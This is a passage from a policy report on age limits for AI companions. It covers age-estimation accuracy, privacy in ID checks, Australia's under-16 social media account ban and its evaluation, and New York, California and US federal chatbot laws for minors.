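A system that seems accurate can therefore be wrong about a third of the people it flags. The proportion depends on what share of users are minors. If 1% of the million users were minors, the same system would flag 9,000 minors and 49,500 adults, so 85% of the people it flagged would be adults.

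Most systems produce a score or an estimated age, and the company sets the cutoff. It can move the cutoff to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 75% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
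| Middle | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Strict | 97% | 15% | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

As the setting gets stricter, the service flags more adults for each additional minor it catches. Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches 15,000 more minors and flags 36,000 more adults, or about 2.4 adults per additional minor. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches only 7,000 more minors and flags 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults per additional minor.

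How strict the setting should be depends on what happens to the people it flags. A wrongly flagged adult loses romantic role play until an appeal succeeds if the company limits features, but loses the whole product if it limits access. A company can therefore be stricter when it limits only features, provided that appeals are quick. There is little research on what happens when appeals are slow. Ma and colleagues found that studies of age checks rarely identify who is responsible when a check wrongly excludes a young user, or how that user can get the decision reversed.

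### Estimating age from a face

Shops face the same trade-off, and some deal with it by asking anyone who looks under 25 for ID, although the age limit is 18. The seven-year margin allows for clerks' bad guesses, but it means a 22-year-old has to show ID.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation software under the same rule. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, which NIST has kept updating and which covered 33 algorithms by August 2025. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. With errors this large, a threshold of exactly 18 would let in a large share of 17-year-olds, so some margin is unavoidable.

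The table shows how often three of the 33 algorithms judged people to be at least 25 or at least 28. Idemia's has the lowest error of the 33 for 17-year-olds at the threshold of 25, Ondato's is in the middle, and Hangzhuo AIlu's has the highest.

| Algorithm | Threshold | Aged 14 | Aged 17 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (lowest error at 17) | 25 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
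| Idemia | 28 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Ondato (middle) | 25 | 1.5% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| Ondato | 28 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (highest error at 17) | 25 | 24.6% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 28 | 10.3% | 26.3% | 32.0% | 44.5% |

These percentages show the share of minors who would get in at ages 14 and 17, and the share of adults who would get in without a further check at 18 and 20. With Idemia's algorithm and a threshold of 25, only 1.9% of 17-year-olds would pass, but 97% of 18-year-olds and 90% of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age another way. Raising the threshold to 28 with Ondato's algorithm would cut the share of 17-year-olds who pass from 7.8% to 1.8%, but raise the share of 20-year-olds who need a second check from 75% to 93%.

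The mistakes are concentrated near the age limit, where they matter least. A 17-year-old who gets in may be only months from legal access, and the better algorithms rarely mistake a 14-year-old for a 25-year-old. The algorithms have also improved. Biometric Update put the lowest error in the first round of tests in 2024 at 4.7%, and its *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that it was 1.7% by May 2026.

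Error rates vary widely between groups, however. One algorithm from the company Innovatrics judged 4.8% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or over on average, but the figure was 17% for girls born in East Africa and zero for boys born in Eastern Europe. A companion app that used this algorithm would protect some girls much less than the average suggests.

Picture quality also affects accuracy. Most algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on office photographs, and a selfie taken in a dark bedroom is probably more like the webcam pictures. Biometric Update describes an algorithm submitted in April 2026 that classified most 16-year-olds in border photographs as adults.

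NIST also didn't test people who were trying to fool the software with make-up or a disguise. A teenager could simply point the camera at an older friend. Some systems ask the user to turn their head, which helps show that a live person is present but not that this person will use the account. The official results, like those of scripted test purchases, therefore probably overstate how well a check works against a determined teenager. But software can check every customer, whereas a clerk may skip the check when busy or embarrassed.

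### Checking a document

People whose estimated age is too low usually have to show ID. An official birth date is more precise than any estimate, but a photograph of a document is easier to fake than the document itself. Companies look for signs of editing and compare the printed details with those in the barcode. According to Liu and Scheffler, many American states don't include a digital signature in the barcode, so a company often can't confirm that the state issued the licence. Staff review doubtful cases, but a good forgery can fool them.

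A teenager can also upload a parent's genuine licence unless the company compares it with a live selfie. Even a sound check may protect only the first visit, because many services store the result on the account or device. If a parent's browser stays logged in as an adult for 30 days, any child who borrows it can use the service as an adult.

Tennessee's law on pornography sites tries to prevent this by requiring a live photograph that matches the ID and a new check after 60 minutes. This probably stops more minors, but adults have to repeatedly submit photos of their faces. Similar rules for AI companions would interrupt a long conversation every hour.

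Some adults can't pass a document check. Transformer cites estimates that 2.6 million Americans have no government ID and that 34.5 million have no current one. Young people are overrepresented among them, and facial estimation also sends young adults to a document check more often than older adults.

### What an online check leaves behind

A shop clerk checks a customer's age by looking at a card for a few seconds and handing it back, but a customer who uploads a licence gives the company a copy of their name, address and ID number. An AI companion company could link that identity to the customer's conversations about sex, loneliness or suicide. Some adults may avoid a lawful product for this reason, even if the data never leaks.

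In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users through a customer service contractor, which had used them to review appeals about age. A promise to delete documents therefore does little to protect users unless it covers appeals and every contractor involved.

A service can reduce the risk by having another company do the check. OpenAI sends users to Persona, which deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI never receives the image, but it may receive the user's date of birth, even though it only needs to know whether the user is over 18. Many American states also restrict what companies keep. Of the 25 states with laws on pornography sites, 18 prohibit keeping personal information once the check is over, and five prohibit keeping it at any time. Tennessee instead requires companies to keep "anonymized" data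 for at least seven years.

It is safer still if the documents never leave the user's phone. The phone can check the evidence itself and send the website only the statement "over 18". But a user can tamper with a phone, and it may not be able to find out whether an ID is still valid. A zero-knowledge proof avoids part of this problem. It works in three steps:

1. The authority that issues the ID adds a digital signature to the data in it.
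2. The user's phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a signed ID whose birth date makes the owner at least 18.
3. The website checks the proof against the authority's public key. It learns that the statement is true and nothing else from the ID.

The website doesn't have to trust the phone or a contractor, and it holds no document that could leak. The user still needs an ID that supports such proofs and usually a fairly modern phone. The method also doesn't stop a company from combining the answer with other data. Alexis Hancock of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out in Transformer's article that a company could notice when a user who was under 18 last week proves they are over 18 now, and add this to their profile.

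Predicting age from behaviour needs no document, but the company has to analyse every user's conversations or habits. A companion company already stores most of this information, so the extra loss of privacy may be small if it uses the prediction only to apply the age limit. It may be tempted to use the prediction for other purposes too. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) warns that smaller chatbot firms, which have less money than OpenAI, could use age data to target advertising.

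The method also determines how many identity documents could be stolen. If the service with a million users demanded ID from everyone, 900,000 adults would have to provide it. If it first predicted ages using the middle setting, at most 45,000 adults would need to appeal, but it would miss 10,000 minors, some of whom a document check would have stopped.

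## What happened when age limits were applied online?

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s cut the share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account by about a fifth in its first three months, but most children kept using the platforms. Half of those who still had an account said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Less is known about limits on AI companions. A week before Australian rules for AI chatbots took effect, the companies behind 30 of 50 popular products had taken no visible step to comply.

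### Australia's limit on social media accounts

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. eSafety considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube, and has told them that asking users to state their age isn't enough on its own. Because the law applies to accounts, a 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. The government has compared the law to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

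eSafety is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. In November and December 2025 it surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each, and it will follow these families for about two years. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the first results, from a smaller survey in March and April 2026. They cover the 803 children who took part in both surveys and were still under 16.

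| Share of children aged 10 to 15, unless stated | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
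| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

All these changes are statistically significant, but the law may not have caused them. It took effect everywhere at once, so the evaluation has no comparison group. Account holding might have risen slightly without the law, because the children were a few months older in the second survey and older children are more likely to have accounts. If so, the survey understates the law's effect. On the other hand, some children may have been reluctant to tell a regulator about an account they were not supposed to have, as young smokers may have been after Tobacco 21.

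Of every 100 children, about 52 had an account before the law. Three months later, 37 of those 52 still had one, 13 did not, and 2 gave unclear answers. But 10 of the 13 were still using a restricted platform without an account of their own, and only 3 had stopped. Another 5 children had an account after the law but not before.

The number of children using a platform fell much less than the number with accounts, except on Snapchat. These percentages follow from eSafety's figures for the five most popular platforms:

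| Platform | Fall in children with an account | Fall in children using it |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 30% | 6% |
| TikTok | 23% | 3% |
| Snapchat | 19% | 11% |
| Instagram | 11% | 3% |
| Facebook | 10% | 1% |

The falls in Instagram and Facebook accounts were not statistically significant, and use fell significantly only on Snapchat. A plausible explanation is that people can watch many videos without logging in, but Snapchat is mainly for messaging friends, which requires an account. An AI companion that remembers its user is more like Snapchat, so losing an account might reduce use more than it did on YouTube. That reasoning would not apply to chatbots that people can use without logging in, as Figueira and colleagues did in their tests.

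Other data also show little change on TikTok. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites figures published in August showing that teenagers' use of the app fell by one percentage point.

### What changed for children and families

In the follow-up survey, 65.4% of children said the law had not affected them, and eSafety found little or no change in their well-being, offline activities or problematic internet use. In written answers, some children said they found it harder to communicate or felt less connected to friends. Others said they got on better with people, felt safer online or felt less pressure to be on social media. Since so few children had stopped using the platforms, these results can't show how stopping would affect them.

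The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, though it appeared only among parents of girls and of 10- to 12-year-olds. Some children may have begun hiding their use, or some parents may have assumed that the ban had worked. In either case, parents are less likely to know when their child runs into trouble online. A badly enforced limit on AI companions could have the same effect, and most parents of children who use companions are already unaware that they do.

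Children also used messaging platforms and online games more often after the law. The share using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and the share using Reddit rose from 6.1% to 9.4% even though the law covers it. Some of this may be children substituting one service for another, but girls sent messages more often without using social media any less, so the law can't be the whole explanation. Children may also message their friends more as they get older.

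Children did not use AI chatbots, assistants or companions significantly more or less often. This is mildly reassuring about the fear that a social media ban will send children to chatbots, but it is a weak test because few children had left social media.

Attitudes changed more than behaviour. Fewer children thought everyone their age was on social media, and the share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. If this continues, fewer children may want accounts, and the law would then have a benefit that doesn't depend on age checks. The head of eSafety, Julie Inman Grant, has said the ban aims at long-term cultural change, according to MLex (2026). That may be true, but a long-term aim also makes it harder to show that the policy has failed.

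### Why so many children kept their accounts

In the follow-up survey, children who still had an account could give more than one reason for it:

- A platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%)
- Their account listed their age as 16 or over (37.1%)
- A platform's age check got their age wrong (18.2%)
- They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID (12.0%)
- A parent helped them get around the limit (10.9%)
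- They opened a new account after losing one (8.5%)
- They used a VPN (7.4%)

The platform is plainly responsible for the first reason. The second involves a lie by the child, but the platform also relied on self-declaration, which eSafety had told companies not to do. Deliberate evasion was less common, though, as eSafety also notes, this may only be because so few children needed it. The British experience with pornography sites suggests that evasion would increase if the checks became stricter.

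Parents gave similar reasons. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) describes a survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February. Among those whose child had kept an account, 66.8% said that a platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. Parents reported that the share of children with accounts had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%, a much larger drop than the children reported. The earlier figure relied on parents' memories, and some parents probably didn't know about accounts their children still had. An evaluation that relied on parents could therefore have made the law look nearly twice as effective as one that relied on children.

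Families also closed some accounts themselves. Among parents whose child had lost an account, 43.6% said the platform had closed one, 36.3% said the child had closed one, and 26.6% said they had closed one themselves.

eSafety listed four faults in how some platforms had carried out the law:

1. They encouraged children to try an age check even if the children had already given an age under 16.
2. They let children repeat the same check until it classed them as 16 or over.
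3. Parents and others had no easy and effective way to report an underage user.
4. They appeared not to have done enough to keep under-16s from having accounts.

The first fault throws away the best evidence a platform has, since few adults claim to be 13. The second can make an accurate check almost useless. Suppose that a check wrongly passes 10% of 15-year-olds, and that each attempt is independent of the last. The chance that a 15-year-old passes at least once in five attempts is

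1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

The true figure would be lower, because real attempts use the same face each time and so aren't independent. But a child can change the lighting or put on make-up before trying again. Limiting the number of attempts would cost a platform almost nothing.

The number of accounts that platforms removed makes the results look much better. eSafety reported that platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked over 300,000 more by March. It also estimates that 8% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 is about 200,000 children, which implies roughly 2.5 million children in that age group. The platforms had therefore acted on nearly two accounts per child, although only about half of 10- to 15-year-olds had been using an account. The total includes inactive accounts and multiple accounts belonging to the same child, as eSafety acknowledges,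 so it is a poor measure of how many children lost access.

### Ten months without a court case

On 31 March 2026, eSafety said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and aimed to decide on enforcement for at least some of them by mid-year. In late May, Inman Grant told the Senate that she had not reached a final decision on whether platforms were taking reasonable steps, as EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports. By 20 October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, expected eSafety to take all five services to the Federal Court, but Stanciuc notes that it had not yet filed a case. Meta said in August that it had removed access to more than 750,000 accounts, and argued that app stores or operating systems should establish users' ages instead.

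One reason for the delay is that eSafety must show that a company failed to take reasonable steps. A tobacco shop's sale to a tester is itself a violation, but finding an Australian child with a TikTok account doesn't prove that TikTok broke the law. eSafety has to examine what steps the company could have taken, how well they would have worked, what they would have cost and which ones it took. This standard is fairer to a company whose good system sometimes fails, but it makes every case long and expensive.

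The government responded in June by announcing plans to double the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. It also planned to let eSafety demand documents about compliance from the platforms and from third parties such as app stores and age assurance firms, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). By October, eSafety's guidance listed a maximum of A$109.2 million. The power to demand documents may matter more than the larger fine, because companies had little reason to fear any fine while eSafety lacked the evidence to take them to court.

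Australia's High Court may strike down the law. Reddit and an advocacy group called the Digital Freedom Project have asked it to do so, arguing that the law burdens the freedom of political communication implied by the constitution. The court heard the case in early November, and the government defended the law as a modest step to limit harm, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026). A company that expects to win has less reason to build an expensive age assurance system in the meantime.

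### What four companion companies did after legal notices

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent legal notices to four AI companion companies requiring them to explain how they protected children. eSafety found that none had meaningful age checks and that most had other gaps in their protections. Its report also describes what each company did next.

| Company | Gaps apart from age checks | What it did after the notice |
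|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | None of the other gaps in eSafety's summary | Introduced age assurance in Australia and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | Didn't refer users to crisis support when they mentioned self-harm; didn't check all its models' outputs for harmful material | Ended free chat, so that users must pay for a subscription |
| Nomi | Didn't refer users to crisis support; had no safety staff or moderators; didn't check all its models | Promised further age assurance |
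| Chub AI | The same three gaps as Nomi | Withdrew from Australia |

eSafety had fined none of them, so for small companies a formal demand for information may be enough to prompt some action. But eSafety's notices were not the only pressure on these companies. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States, and new Australian rules were due in March.

The four responses also differ greatly in how much they protect minors. Chai's subscription is an obstacle for a child without a bank card, but it doesn't establish anyone's age, and a teenager who pays gets the same companion as before. Nomi had only made a promise. Chub AI's withdrawal blocks Australian children from using Chub AI unless they have a VPN, but it also blocks Australian adults.

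Character.AI went furthest by barring minors from chat. They can still use other parts of the service, but chat is what makes it a companion, so the change amounts to an access limit. It is also a natural experiment, because a popular companion became unavailable to minors while most of its competitors remained available.

eSafety's evaluation can't show what this did to Character.AI's young users, although its two surveys fell before and after the change in Australia. It asked about AI chatbots, assistants and companions together. Only about 4% of Australian children use a companion in a given month, or roughly 32 of the 803 in the sample. Even if all of them had stopped, the overall result would hardly have changed. A useful study would find several hundred former users and ask whether they had passed the check as adults, moved to another companion or a general-purpose chatbot, or given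 up. It would also compare their sleep, mood and time with friends with those of teenagers whose companion was still available.

### The Australian rules for chatbots

Since 9 March 2026, Australian industry codes have required AI chatbots to keep pornography, extreme violence and material about self-harm and eating disorders from users under 18. A company can comply by identifying which users are minors or by making its chatbot refuse to produce such material for anyone. According to eSafety, AI companions must also give appropriate crisis and mental health information, and a company that ignores a direction to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

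The codes are therefore feature limits, and a company can avoid age checks altogether by filtering the restricted material for adults too. But the codes do little about dependence. A companion could make a 14-year-old feel guilty for logging off and still comply fully, as long as it never produced the restricted material. An eSafety spokesperson told Reuters that the regulator was concerned about emotional manipulation by companions, but the list covers only what a chatbot produces, not how attached the user becomes.

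A week before the deadline, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products (*Exclusive-Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines*). It asked each chatbot for restricted content, read the companies' policies and contacted the companies.

- Nine had introduced or announced age assurance.
- Eleven had filters for all users or planned to block Australians.
- Thirty had taken no apparent steps.

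Most of the large assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, had started to introduce age assurance or filters, but three-quarters of the companions had neither introduced these measures nor planned to. One-sixth of the companions didn't publish the email address for reporting breaches that the codes also require.

The review measured how prepared companies were before the rules took effect, not how many broke them afterward. Some companies, including Nomi, Candy AI and Kindroid, had told Reuters they would comply, and others may have made unannounced changes at the last minute. A reporter's test prompts could also fail to trigger a filter that works only on some requests, or fail to show that a filter stops working after a longer conversation.

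Even so, the gap between large and small services makes the rules more likely to send determined teenagers to obscure companions. eSafety seems aware of this, and told Reuters that it might act against search engines and app stores that give access to services that don't comply.

### Failed or unenforced?

Evidence from the first three months of Australia's age limit suggests that platforms rarely turned children away. About 71% of the children who had an account before the law still had one, and the most common reason was that a platform had never asked their age. "Unenforced" therefore describes the limit better than "failed". It would have failed if platforms had turned children away and the children had got back in, or had gained nothing from being kept out.

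Compliance with tobacco age limits was once poor too. Most shops in the Massachusetts trial sold to minors at the start, and average compliance in state tests was still only 77% five years after the Synar Amendment. It is therefore too early to call Australia's law a failure based on a survey from its fourth month.

But stricter enforcement might not solve the problem. In the same trial, enforcement made most shops obey, yet smoking among pupils didn't fall. Australian children could likewise get around stricter checks by using someone else's face, lying about their age or moving to another platform. Some may already be doing so. About 35% of children with accounts said that a platform had closed one because of the law, but only about 25% had no account left three months later. So at least a quarter of those who lost an account still had one, either because another platform had not acted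 or because they had got back in.

A separate problem is that the law restricts only accounts, so children can still legally use the platforms without one. Most children who lost all their accounts did this, and enforcement cannot prevent it. This may be acceptable if accounts cause most of the harm, for example through direct messages and personalised feeds, but then a fall in total use is the wrong measure of the law's success.

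Several kinds of evidence could show whether the limit would work if eSafety enforced it:

| Evidence | If the limit works once enforced | If it fails even when enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Children's reasons for keeping accounts | Fewer say that nobody asked their age, and fewer have accounts | Fewer say that nobody asked, but more get around the check |
| Platforms that tighten their checks at different times | Children use each platform less soon after it does so | Use hardly changes, or moves to platforms with weaker checks |
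| Children who lose all their accounts | Most are still without one months later | Most soon have another |
| Children just under and just over 16 | Account holding jumps at 16 | Account holding rises smoothly with age |

The last comparison uses the method that Carpenter and Dobkin applied to alcohol. It would need a large sample and true birth dates, which the platforms don't have. A smooth rise at 16 could also occur if nobody enforced the law, so researchers would have to measure compliance separately. Test accounts are the most direct way to do this, since the platforms' own figures can mislead. In November 2026, Inman Grant argued that company assurances can't establish whether safeguards work and that regulators need the power to examine the systems directly, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

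eSafety's evaluation could supply much of the rest. It scheduled further surveys for June and July 2026, for the end of that year and for the end of 2027. Larger samples will let it compare children who kept their accounts with those who lost them, though the two groups may have differed from the start. It also plans to track some participants' phones, which would show whether children use the platforms as little as they say they do.

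For AI companions, the easiest test would be to repeat Reuters' review at regular intervals. If most of the 30 products had added filters or age checks once eSafety began issuing directions, that would suggest the companies had just been slow to prepare. If they still had neither after eSafety had fined some of their competitors, fines alone would probably not be enough to make companies of that size comply. Even if every company obeyed the codes, researchers would still have to find out whether minors had moved to products outside the top 50.

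## What do laws on AI companions require, and will they survive in court?

New York and California let minors use AI companions but restrict how the products may interact with them. The main federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would bar minors from using companions at all. Courts could strike down some of these rules even if they work well, because American judges may treat a chatbot's words as speech, which the Constitution protects far more strongly than the sale of cigarettes. Rules against sexual conversations with minors seem most likely to survive a challenge, and a complete ban seems least likely to.

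### Access limits and feature limits

Legislators can either bar minors from using chatbots or require companies to remove the harmful features. They have little such choice with tobacco, because a company can't take the harm out of a cigarette.

A law that restricts a companion's features can have much the same effect as an age limit. In 2025 California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering children a companion that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. No company can promise that a language model will never produce a harmful sentence, so the safest response would have been to turn away everyone under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its restrictions could amount to a ban (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025).

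A company can also comply with a feature limit by removing the feature for everyone, which avoids age checks but leaves adults with a product designed for children.

### New York's twelve barred features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve features that companies may not provide to minors. They fall roughly into four groups:

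- **Acting like a person.** The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, even as a fictional character. It may not claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, or mislead minors about being a machine.
- **Drawing the user in.** It may not flatter the user, ask about their feelings unprompted, or put engagement ahead of its own safety rules. It also may not use personal or health information that the user shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago.
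- **Dangerous content.** It may not promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourage secrecy or isolation, or produce sexually explicit material.
- **Later additions.** The attorney general may add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

A company may offer these features only to users it has verified are adults, so someone whose age is unknown gets the same version as a 12-year-old. The company can accept a user's claim to be a minor without checking it. Companies must offer at least two ways to prove age, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must delete the data afterwards unless another law requires them to keep it.

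Read literally, the law covers much more than romance. A 16-year-old couldn't ask a chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln for a history project, because Lincoln is a human character. An adult would have to pass an age check before a chatbot could remember their diabetes diagnosis from last week. Prosecutors may never pursue such cases, but the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so cautious companies may remove harmless features too.

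### California's two laws

California began with SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It requires companies to have a plan for users who mention suicide, and to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if people might think it is human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to have sex. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, lists these duties.

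That bill, SB 1119, became law on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. The text, which the legislative tracking site GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, lets a company bar minors if it prefers. A company that admits them must do the following from 1 July 2027:

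1. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures against them.
2. By default, turn off memory of earlier conversations and push notifications, and limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, although the memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds.
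3. Take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour.

The 14 behaviors include simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. Discouraging breaks would probably include making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, which Australia's codes for chatbots do not restrict.

Large companies must also commission an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with revenue below $500 million, probably including most firms that specialise in companions, are exempt until 2032. The stricter June draft would have required annual audits and given researchers access to audit data.

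Unlike New York's ban, Adam's Law makes an allowance for reasonable measures, so a Californian company that takes them doesn't break the law every time its chatbot flatters a child. California's age check is also weaker than New York's, because companies can rely on an age bracket sent by the phone's operating system or app store, based on the age someone entered when setting up the device. Parents who set up a child's phone have less reason to lie than the child does, but nobody checks what they enter.

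If a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text lets the company either notify a parent whose account is linked or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company must try to tell a parent once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. Lecher describes a stricter requirement, reporting that a company must alert parents when its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

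Adam's Law may also leave companies without specific duties towards known minors for six months, unless the legislature fixes the dates. It deletes those duties from SB 243, probably from 1 January 2027, because most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. But the replacement duties start in July 2027. The suicide protocol for all users will remain in force in the meantime.

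### The bills in Congress

The GUARD Act exists in two different versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 30 April, would require every chatbot user in the country, including people who want help with a spreadsheet, to open an account and prove their age. Companies would then have to keep minors from using AI companions.

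The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), in a substitute text by Senator Josh Hawley, would require accounts and age checks only for AI companions. Companies would freeze existing companion accounts on the day the law took effect and restore them only for users who prove they are adults. A typed birth date wouldn't count as proof. Every public chatbot, not just companions, would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is not human and doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. Each violation of the rules on companions could cost up to $250,000. States could keep any law that protects users at least as well.

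Rival bills would let minors keep using AI companions. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced one in June that emphasises safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another, by Senators Kim and Husted, would require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from having romantic interactions with children or encouraging self-harm, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

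Only a much milder measure has passed either chamber. On 29 June the House approved the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). The act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and it also covers disappearing messages and pornography sites. On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four competing bills, some of which deal with chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The committee approved one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). The two chambers still have to agree on a text.

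Congress could also override the states' laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could displace New York's and California's rules without a court considering whether they violate free speech. The KIDS Act contains no clause overriding state AI laws, but 44 state attorneys general warned that it could still limit their power to enforce stronger protections for children.

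### What each text means for a general-purpose chatbot

Many minors have personal conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT, so the number of children a law affects depends largely on how it defines a companion. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms have been trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

| Text | Which chatbots it restricts for minors | What a general-purpose chatbot must do |
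|---|---|---|
| New York | Any generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, except narrow tools such as customer service bots | Remove the twelve features for everyone it hasn't confirmed to be an adult |
| California | Any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with some exceptions | Apply the safeguards to minors or to everyone, or bar minors |
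| GUARD Act, Senate substitute | One that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows affection, responds to emotional disclosures or keeps up a persona | Exclude minors if it behaves like this |
| GUARD Act, House bill | One designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Check every user's age, and exclude minors if it meets the definition |

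California classifies a chatbot by what it can do, whatever its maker calls it. CalMatters (2025) described SB 243 as covering ChatGPT, and Adam's Law uses the same definition. If CalMatters is right, a 17-year-old who spends two hours on homework with ChatGPT will reach the daily limit unless a parent has changed it. But the limit applies to each company separately, so she could continue with Gemini.

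Suppose a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT on Monday that her friends have left her out, and on Tuesday it asks how she feels about them. In New York, ChatGPT would be using two barred features, because it asked about her feelings unprompted and used personal information from an earlier session. In California, ChatGPT could remember Monday's conversation only if a parent had turned memory on, and the question would then be lawful as long as it didn't encourage her to rely on ChatGPT for support. Under the Senate's GUARD Act, the exchange could make ChatGPT count as a companion, and OpenAI would then have to stop her from using it or remove the behaviour. The KIDS Act would only require ChatGPT to tell her that it is AI.

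Australia and Britain rely less on lists of behaviour. Australia's digital duty of care would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, so companies would have to work out which features are dangerous. The British government said in February 2026 that it would bring all AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content and consult on restricting children's use of them. A general duty is harder to evade than a list, but companies also find it harder to know whether they have complied.

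### The case for these laws

Supporters of feature limits argue that companies chose to make chatbots flatter and befriend children, and can choose not to. Common Sense Media, which supported New York's bill, makes this case in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The aim is to stop chatbots from simulating companionship with minors through personality, emotional engagement and the use of personal data, and to hold companies accountable if their chatbots do so.

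Some evidence suggests that companies won't make these changes unprompted. The California committee's analysis cites a Stanford study in which AI endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet users trusted such chatbots more. If flattery attracts customers, the finding supports Bernstein's argument that no company can afford to remove it alone. The study measured attitudes after brief use, so it can't show how much a year of flattery affects a teenager.

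Supporters of access limits can reply that design rules are difficult to enforce. An inspector can easily test whether a 15-year-old can open an account, but may struggle to decide whether a companion's praise was excessive, and the answer could change with the next software update. Access limits also cover harms, such as dependence, that companies may be unable to prevent through design, and they don't require legislators to predict which features will be harmful.

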